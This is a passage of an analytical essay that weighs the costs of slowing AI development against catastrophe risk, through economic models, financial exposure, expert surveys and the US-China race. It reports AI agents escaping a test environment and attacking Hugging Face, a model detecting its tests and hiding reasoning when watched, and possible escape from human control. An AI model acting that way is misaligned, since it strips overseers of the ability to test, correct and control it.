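The loss is about two and a half days of world output on Acemoglu's estimate and nearly four weeks on Goldman's. The last column leaves out gains from existing models. Both estimates mostly cover office tasks that 2023 models, or slightly better ones, could help with, so the share of the gains that depends on stronger models may well be small. Nobody has measured that share, and the quarter is only an illustration.

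In the explosive case, where the economy grows by 30% a year, starting a year late leaves it about 21% smaller at every later date than it would have been. It still reaches each level of wealth, but just under a year later. Even a 5% chance of this case adds $1.35 trillion to the expected first-year loss, about twice Acemoglu's total for the whole decade. As with deaths in medicine, the expected cost of delay depends mostly on the most optimistic future a person takes seriously.

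### More than $3 trillion of commitments

A slowdown could also reduce output more immediately, by unsettling the investors who have paid for the expansion. The US Federal Reserve reported in November that borrowing for advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October, nearly a third of new debt from financially sound companies outside finance. CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) adds that debts, guarantees and leases on this infrastructure could exceed $3 trillion.

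Much of that sum does not appear as debt in company accounts. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that seven large technology companies had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had yet to begin. Their ordinary debt was still below $1 trillion. The Bank of England's figure of more than $4 trillion, reported in 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, also includes ordinary debt, so it would be wrong to add the two totals.

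A pause would threaten the part of the $3 trillion in commitments that companies planned for training stronger models, along with the profits investors expected those models to earn. The commitments also include power contracts and data centres that can serve customers with existing models. If a fifth of the commitments lost their purpose, companies would have to cancel, renegotiate or reuse about $600 billion worth. Telecoms companies overbuilt in a similar way in the 1990s, but their cables stayed useful for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. A long pause would therefore waste more of the equipment than a short one.

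Losses could spread because the companies finance one another. Chipmakers and cloud companies invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on chips or computing power from the same investors. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and the utilities that supply them. The Federal Reserve thinks the biggest technology companies might absorb the losses in a downturn and so protect everyone else, but also warns that they could owe far more than their balance sheets show.

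Markets had a partial test in November, when the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, then recovered some of it. The Bank of England judged that the effects on other markets were limited. Afterwards, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and some companies shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The episode suggests that the financial system can withstand a large fall in share prices, but it offers less reassurance about defaults, which hurt lenders directly and did not happen on a large scale.

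The lost investment would also hurt the real economy. AI spending has contributed significantly to American growth this year. A cut of $300 billion a year would equal about 1% of American output, though output would fall by less than that because much of the money buys imported chips. But the Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so less of it could make mortgages and other investment cheaper.

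The cost of a slowdown should include only the probability or severity it adds to a crash, though opponents sometimes count the whole crash. A crash could happen anyway. The Financial Stability Board warned in November that companies could default if AI earnings disappoint, as 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) reports. Waiting to slow down could also increase the losses, because commitments are still growing, and a sudden halt in 2028 could affect much more debt than one announced in advance in 2027.

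### What can be recovered

In the calculation based on Goldman's estimate, the world is as rich in the eleventh year with the delay as without it. People never get back the income they missed before then, and for someone poor or near the end of life that can be a serious loss. But the knowledge, factories and workers needed for the later output still exist. Recoveries from financial crises are less complete. After 2008, output in several countries stayed below its earlier trend for many years, because firms had stopped investing and people had lost skills while out of work. If a pause set off such a crisis, the crisis could cost far more than the delay itself.

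Even then, governments have tools to repair the damage. A central bank can lend to a bank that has run out of cash, a deposit insurer can repay savers, and an exchange can sometimes cancel faulty trades. These tools work because somebody still controls the money, the records and the institutions.

Later fixes don't work on everything. A thief who has copied encrypted bank records can keep them until someone breaks the cipher, and no later patch will recover them. Once a developer has released a model for download, it can't recall the copies. If AI systems escaped human control, there might be no authority left that could undo what they did, and the extra output from an earlier start would not restore that power.

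## Weighing catastrophe risk against the cost of delay

Delaying AI could cause permanent losses, as a catastrophe could. The world can mostly make up lost income later, but people who die waiting for a cure are lost for good, just as a destroyed civilisation would be. Comparing the harm from delay with the harm from catastrophe requires a common unit, such as years of life or a measure of well-being that covers both income and survival. Several researchers have built models that make this comparison and are simple enough to check by hand. Working through them shows which assumptions determine whether a delay is worthwhile.

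### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With P as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

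(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever P is below 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much life success would add. If it added only 20 years, raising the average from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom told critics that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The figure also has little bearing on a pause, since few supporters of a pause want to give up superintelligence for ever. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to Bostrom to favour building it eventually. It is more useful to compare launching now with launching later.

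### What a year's wait has to achieve

Suppose everyone waits one more year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people (one in 40) die during that year, and each of them misses a 1 − P chance of the long life. The others get an extra year of ordinary life first, which is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, or about 0.07%. In return, safety research lowers P. Waiting raises life expectancy as long as:

yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

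Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%) and m1 is the rate after a successful one (0.07%). At P = 20%, the right-hand side is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 1.9 percentage points. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20% to 17%, but not if it cuts it only to 19%.

This condition follows from the life expectancy formula in Bostrom's appendix, and it explains his results. If P starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it initially falls by about 2.1 points a year, slightly more than the 1.9 required. The decline soon slows to below the required rate, so the best wait is only eight months. If P halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If P falls by just a hundredth of its value each year, it falls too slowly to justify waiting, and an immediate launch is best.

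The optimal wait of eight months is less precise than it looks. In that example, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years would lower life expectancy by about 2%, to 1,094 years, but would also reduce the risk of everyone dying from 20% to 12%. Someone with even a mild extra reason to avoid extinction could easily prefer the longer wait.

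The model's death rate is also too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years people have left on average, which would be right if people were equally likely to die at any age. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population, because most people alive today are far from old age. Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% lowers the required fall at P = 20% from 1.9 points to 0.5. If P falls by a tenth a year, the best wait then grows from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for an aging population.

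Bostrom adds several refinements of his own to the same example. Valuing each year of life 3% less than the one before lengthens the best wait to 2.6 years, because distant centuries then count for little. If life after a success is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best. If extra years lose value as a life gets longer, the best wait is 1.1 years. Each refinement is reasonable, and together they lengthen or shorten the best wait by a couple of years, which is less than the effect of using the actual death rate.

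Bostrom also considers when to wait. He favors reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing before release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research speeds up once superintelligence exists in the laboratory, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk, which starts at 20%, falls by a tenth each year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, and at 25% for the next year. The best pause in this scenario lasts 3.6 months, between the system being ready and its release. If developers could also choose how fast to get there, the best launch would come 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would.

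Anyone who accepts this version should oppose a pause today and support one later. But that conclusion depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured, and on the developer keeping the finished system under control while studying it. The second assumption is harder to take for granted because OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July.

### Counting people not yet born

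All these calculations count only people alive today. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, delay is much less harmful, because ordinary deaths don't end humanity. From this view, the main danger of delay is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could destroy humanity before superintelligence can help prevent it.

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch itself. The best time to launch is when the probability of success is growing, in proportion, exactly as fast as the background risk uses it up. Waiting pays while:

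yearly fall in P > k × (1 − P)

where k is the yearly background risk of extinction. If k is 0.1% and P is 20%, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only 0.08 points. If P falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years, by which time P is just under 1%.

The 0.1% background risk is also a guess. If it were 1% a year, the required fall would be 0.8 points and the best wait would be eight years. So people who think the world is already very dangerous have a reason to hurry, even if they care mostly about the distant future. A government might also consider the risk of its own destruction instead of humanity's. If it put that risk at 1% a year, it would launch with a catastrophe risk of nearly 9%, which would be a bad trade-off for everyone else.

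The table gives the fall in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, that a one-year wait has to achieve.

| What counts | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people; success brings 1,400 years | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| The same, with the actual death rate | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Living people; success adds only 20 years | 0.7 | 0.3 | None: waiting pays anyway |
| Humanity's survival; background risk 0.1% a year | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

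Even counting only people alive today, the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay may be smaller than the table suggests. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would save nearly everyone almost at once. If treatments instead reached patients slowly and prevented 5% of deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 3.1 million additional deaths, or 0.04% of the people alive. If every life counts equally, that delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.04 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the 1.9 points in his model. People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different medical benefits from AI.

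*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes giving the far future so much weight, and objects to a framework that exempts AI from the tools people use to judge housing policy, medical decisions and even war. The objection is fair against arguments in which any reduction in extinction risk, however tiny, outweighs everything else. It is weaker against a delay of a few years, which can be worthwhile for people alive today if each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point.

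### Extra income and extra life

Delay also means lost income, which a count of years of life leaves out. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of ending humanity each year. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

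If extinction would destroy something worth six years' consumption, a 1% yearly risk of extinction makes the expected loss from an extra year of AI 6% of a year's consumption. That year of AI also raises consumption by 10%, so running the AI is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off immediately. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the important result is that doubling the risk reverses the decision.

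At a 1% annual risk of extinction, whether the AI is worth its risk depends on how fast extra income loses value. Under one common assumption, logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises slowly as people get richer, and consumption must grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the level at which the AI is no longer worth its risk. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. By comparison, American output per person only doubled in the past 40 years, according to *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

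If each doubling of consumption instead adds half as much well-being as the previous one, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. With Jones's figures, even unlimited wealth would then make life only about a sixth better than the average American's life today, so nobody should accept more than a 14% risk of extinction to get it. Economists use both this assumption and the previous one, but only the previous one supports taking a one-in-three gamble.

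Jones finds an exception if AI also lengthens lives. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra income does, so they can justify large risks even on the cautious assumption. This agrees with Bostrom's result and makes medicine much more important than economic growth in the case against delay. On Goldman Sachs's estimate, a one-year delay costs about 7% of a year's output. If each year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, the life of an average American with 40 years left is worth 240 years of consumption. If we value everyone's life at that rate, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points would be worth about as much to living people as the lost output.

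Poorer people have a stronger claim to the growth, because extra income does more for them. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at 3.7 times their own yearly consumption, compared with six times for the average American. That person would want to keep the AI running at a 2% yearly risk, while the average American would switch it off. A decision that suits rich countries might therefore be wrong for much of the world, but only if the poor receive the growth.

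The model can't determine whether a one-year pause is worthwhile, because it treats the risk in each year of use as the same however long society waits. It shows how much risk AI's benefits could justify, while Bostrom's model covers what a delay must achieve to be worthwhile.

### Learning before adopting

Waiting can also be valuable because it gives people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast different sectors should adopt a transformative technology when society learns about its risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and speeding up later.

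The case for delay is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case wide use brings no benefits and causes a loss of 100. Immediate adoption is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60 on average. If society can find out within a year whether the technology is harmful, waiting gives up one year's benefits but avoids the loss, and is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72. But if society could undo the harm and so reduce the loss to 10, immediate adoption would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10, or 78, which is more than waiting.

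The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that, surprisingly, faster growth in the technology can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. A more productive system then does more harm if something goes wrong, so it is more valuable to find faults before everyone depends on it. Companies will adopt too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the paper tentatively favours a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

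This argument supports caution about using AI in power grids or weapons more directly than it supports a pause in training. It also depends on the danger becoming clearer with time. If people can learn about a danger only by building stronger systems, they will learn little during a complete halt. Gradual adoption also offers limited protection from a system that can escape during testing, before any sector has adopted it.

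### How likely is a catastrophe?

Quartz reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI causes an existential disaster. In their late 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues got medians of 5% or 10%, depending on how they worded the question. The question with the higher median asked about people being unable to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so its median should have been no higher than the other. This suggests that many respondents don't hold a firm view.

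Some people who work on the problem full time give much higher figures, including those above 90% that Soares mentions. The podcast host Robert Wiblin thinks a disaster from misaligned superintelligence or some other failure is more likely than not unless companies get more time to test their models. He interviews many of the specialists, but people who expect a catastrophe are also more likely to make a career of preventing one, which could raise the specialists' estimates. Researchers who build AI have an incentive to give lower ones.

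Nobody has a track record of predicting events like this, so these figures are informed opinions rather than measurements. They also differ in whether they cover only human extinction or also a permanent loss of control, and in whether they apply to this century or have no end date. People may also assume that developers will be careful or that governments will step in. Someone who says 5% on that basis might give a higher figure for an immediate launch.

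A median can be unaffected by the estimates that matter most in an expected-value calculation. If seven of ten experts put the risk at 3% and the other three put it at 50%, the median is 3% but the mean is 17%. Someone who trusts all ten equally should use the mean, and someone who uses 3% needs a reason to dismiss the three higher estimates.

If the risk is 5%, a year's delay must remove nearly half of it to be worthwhile under the assumptions in the table's first row, which seems more than one year's research could achieve. Under those in the last row, the delay need only remove a fiftieth. The surveys alone therefore don't support either side, because a 5% risk is compatible with both launching quickly and waiting for decades.

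### Objections to the calculation

Few of Bostrom's critics dispute the arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish, and that it measures people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

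In reply to readers who raised similar points, Bostrom said he doesn't consider the interests of living people the only correct standard. He sees them as one part of a more complicated moral view and thinks it helps to work out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, since they often leave debts to later generations. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that countries plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

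Another reader of Bostrom tested how much this disagreement matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Living people would still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would be around 6% instead of 19%. This is the most damaging objection to the short waits, because it requires only modest concern for the future and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

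Bostrom likens the launch to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. This comparison raises an objection about consent, because nobody could opt out of a failed launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, though he grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a related criticism by separating what a choice would do from who should make it. He expects imperfect institutions to decide anyway, so he wants to know how people could influence them for the better. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give a company the right to act on the result.

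Average life expectancy also doesn't show who benefits. If a successful launch gave only one person in a hundred the 1,400-year life and left everyone else with 40 years, the average would rise to 53.6 years. Launching would then increase the average at any risk of catastrophe below 25%, even though 99 people in a hundred would face that risk without gaining anything. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and people may gain more than others, but sets that problem aside.

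In Bostrom's analysis, the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year gains from a year's wait only if it cuts a 20% catastrophe risk by at least about 8 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year, because their risk of dying is already about as low as it would be after a successful launch. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, it should accept shorter delays.

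The argument weakens if people have already had most of what life can offer by about 70. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The finding shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would gamble their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. His reply works for the timing of benefits, but less well for a catastrophe that would also prevent every later generation from existing.

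Critics have also complained that the inputs are invented. Bostrom agreed that he picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. The choice has a fairly small effect. At a 20% risk, raising the figure to a million years would change the required fall from 1.9 points to 2.0, and lowering it to 200 years would change it to 1.5. The result depends much more on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. A reader also found a mistake in Bostrom's main table. For a 95% risk that falls by a hundredth of its value each year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

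The choice between superintelligence and ordinary ageing is also too narrow. Existing AI or conventional research might slow ageing without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom includes such a breakthrough as a variation and finds that it makes the best pause longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. His basic model leaves out side effects of the pause, such as secret projects or a recession, though he lists 14 ways an attempt to slow AI could backfire.

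### Who has to prove what

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for shared protocols to ensure that advanced systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard used in criminal trials. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) treats this as a call to regulate a technology before it spreads. He notes that such calls are unusual in the economics of innovation, where the common worry is that new technology arrives too slowly. He describes the proposal as a pause on adopting AI, although it covered only the training of stronger models.

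A decision-maker using expected-value reasoning estimates the risk, the benefits and the rate of safety progress, then picks the option with the best average result. The institute's standard requires developers to show that a system is safe, and to wait if the evidence is unclear. Suppose the evidence fits any risk between 1% and 30%. A decision-maker using Bostrom's model might take the middle of that range and launch within a few years. A regulator applying the institute's standard would not allow a launch until developers had ruled out the higher figures.

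A strict burden of proof and expected-value reasoning can still give similar results. If "beyond a reasonable doubt" means a risk of at most 1%, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, developers would meet the standard after 28 years. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would wait almost the same time, 29 years, under Binder's condition with a background risk of 0.1%. But in Bostrom's model, a 28-year wait would reduce living people's life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 700.

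There are good practical reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They know the most about their own systems and can pay for tests, while outsiders would have to prove a danger using evidence the companies hold. Developers also profit from a launch while other people share the risk. A regulator who wrongly delays a safe system can correct the mistake later, but nobody could undo the release of a system that takes control.

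But the criminal standard may be impossible to meet. No series of tests can rule out every failure in a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The standard also sets no limit on the harm that delay may cause. Bostrom points out that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either, so a supporter of faster development could just as well demand proof that a delay is safe.

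Some philosophers would require caution without calculating expected values. Klotz (2026) uses the precautionary principle in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* to argue that uncertainty about the value of general intelligence creates a duty to be cautious about building it. He points out that humans already threaten their own survival after about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence. Even AI with good intentions might share this weakness. The comparison is shaky because he sets the age of one species against the age of whole groups of related species, and he picks groups that happened to survive. A duty of caution also leaves open how long a regulator should wait and what evidence would be enough.

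Drug regulation offers a middle course. A company has to provide the evidence, but regulators can approve a cancer drug with dangerous side effects if the expected benefits outweigh them. The same approach to AI would keep the burden of proof on developers and still count the patients who are waiting. Bostrom considers a rule of this general kind possibly better than an outright ban, but expects officials would struggle to define the safety criteria precisely enough. In his own calculations, launching sooner after good test results and later after bad ones does better than any date chosen in advance.

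### What the public wants

American voters' views are much closer to the institute's position than to support for an early launch. After the midterm elections in November 2026, Wiblin reported that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, as do almost 80% of Republicans. These figures suggest that most Americans don't want companies alone to set the pace.

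These polls don't show how much delay people would accept. A person can support safety rules that slow development a little and still oppose a 20-year wait, particularly if a relative has a disease that stronger AI might cure. The 2025 campaign poll on banning superintelligence had a similar limitation. A more informative poll would specify the length of a delay, how much it might reduce the risk, and how many treatments it might postpone. Many respondents would doubt all three numbers, as experts do.

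Public opinion is relevant to consent, because the public would bear the risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. American polls are of limited use even on consent, because Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. The majority that Haggstrom wants would have to include people whose countries have no frontier developer and who have no vote on what the developers do.

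## Checking whether a slowdown would buy safety

Every calculation of how long to wait assumes that the risk falls in the meantime. For that to happen, developers have to use the time for safety work, careless rivals have to stay behind, and companies that promise restraint have to keep their promise. If any of these conditions fails, a slowdown could harm patients and investors without reducing the danger.

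### What researchers could do with the time

Some safety work, such as securing servers, needs only time and staff, so engineers can do it without waiting for a stronger model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei, its CEO, says the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment, making a model's aims match what its developers intend.

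Testing is a more urgent problem. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. With another year, researchers could build tests that look more like ordinary work and try them on models that can detect current tests.

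Researchers could also learn to rely less on what models write. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to find patterns that appear when, for example, it represents a statement as false. If one pattern appeared whenever a model was deceiving someone, a monitor could check for it even when the written reasoning looked harmless. The hard part is showing that a pattern found in one model means the same thing in its successor. Alignment researchers can also run controlled experiments on behaviors such as persistence, which was part of the reason OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. For example, they can train copies of one model with different rewards and see which copies give up on an impossible task.

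All of this can start with existing models, but some people think safety research needs stronger ones because the most dangerous behaviour may appear only at higher capability. Amodei's view that 2023 was too early for a pause depends on this argument, as does Bostrom's preference for pausing just before release. But somebody in 2028 could say the same about the models of 2026. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers have little time to study each one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 seven weeks later, so a six-month study of either could be out of date before it was finished.

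There is little agreement on how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers will learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI speeding up their work. Neither man can cite a measured rate of progress. If Lifland is right, a short delay would mainly be useful for negotiating a longer one.

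A delay can also set back capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's six-week postponement and estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If it continued this practice until AI had taken over the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week postponement because it recurs with every new model. These projections are very uncertain, but it makes sense that delaying one stage of development achieves little while the others continue.

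Companies can also increase safety work by moving researchers to it from other projects. If 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety, a one-year delay adds 100 researcher-years of safety work. Moving another 100 researchers to safety for a year adds the same amount without a fixed delay, and also slows the other research a little. One reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers to safety. Fist and colleagues would encourage the same shift across the industry if automated research passed a danger threshold.

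### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' situation to a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. In the table, higher numbers are better, and company A's number comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
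|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A should therefore race in either case, and so should B. Both then get 1 point, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. A promise to slow down changes this only if breaking it carries a penalty larger than the one point a company gains by racing.

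People who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about these numbers. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead amounts to replacing the 0 with an enormous loss. The economist Jason Furman sees less at stake. He told the Harvard Gazette that being first will probably matter only in some areas, while AI going rogue would be a shared problem (Sweet, 2026, *Who’ll win AI race?*). On that view, a company that races alone also endangers itself. If that danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, A does better to slow as long as B slows too. A would still race if it expected B to race, so the companies need to trust each other, and good evidence that the other has slowed could be enough.

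Automated research would make a company that pauses first fall further behind. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI did all of its research, the competitor could make several months of progress, at today's pace, in that month. Companies that expect this have a reason to agree on restraint soon.

A company also risks less by slowing first if it can quickly find out that the others haven't followed. If it notices within a month and returns to full speed, it has lost about a month. How much that loss matters depends on the company's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability.

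### How long is the lead?

Most estimates put the United States about six months ahead of China in AI. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave that figure in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) attributes a similar figure to Western experts. Public figures have claimed much larger and much smaller leads. PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. 'leading China by a lot' in AI?* quotes President Trump saying the United States led by "a lot", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, saying China was "nanoseconds" behind.

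Measured gaps differ because researchers compare different models in different ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best model that anyone can download and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It grew because another 29 days had passed, and it will shrink again when a better open model appears. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, based on METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American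 models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, by a combined score | About 3 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of software task | 4.4 months |
| AI Futures Project | The United States and China | 4–8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
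| ChinaTalk | Released Chinese and American models | 6–7 months, plus about 2 for unreleased American models |

Raschka's estimate of three months therefore doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project's four to eight months. He compares open with closed models, and both kinds exist in each country. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. His method also leaves out unreleased models. American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the gap between released models understates the American lead. Public tests may understate it too, because developers can train on the questions. Companies' own comparisons need even more care. Moonshot claimed that its earlier Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China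 AI Competition* (2026), but Raschka found it 95 days behind when it came out.

Slowing down could lose this lead. Suppose the leader is one year from a dangerous level of capability at full speed. At half speed, it gets there in two years, which adds a year for safety work. But a rival six months behind that doesn't slow down gets there first, in 18 months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, so on this simple reckoning they couldn't take the extra year or two he wants and stay ahead unless China slowed too.

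ChinaTalk argues that this calculation is too pessimistic, because Chinese companies gain a great deal by following American ones. They train on the output of American models (distillation), copy proven methods, and buy training data after its price has fallen. Without this help, China would be 13–14 months behind. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. The effect should be strongest near the frontier, because companies further behind can still learn from existing models.

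ChinaTalk also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American companies' advantage in compute, about 16 to 1, should give them a lead of around 13 months. That advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds equally to the lead, giving up half their compute would shorten American companies' lead by about three months, and giving up three-quarters would shorten it by six and a half. The first cut would be tolerable, but the second would erase nearly all of today's lead. Much depends on whether Chinese companies keep their access to American models. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but expects attackers to find ways around them.

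Even a larger lead might not persuade governments to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer, Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Whenever the lead in models looks comfortable, people cite China's engineers or its electricity supply. But of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and electricity can't replace missing chips. When no lead is ever enough, the demand to get further ahead first becomes a permanent objection, so anyone who makes it in good faith should be able to say how large a lead would be enough.

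### Washington and Beijing

The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Trump adviser David Sacks has said that "every month counts" because the lead is so short (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). The administration has still grown more interested in safety this year. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August it met the large developers to settle the terms of a voluntary review of frontier models, and smaller companies were annoyed that the rules were private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

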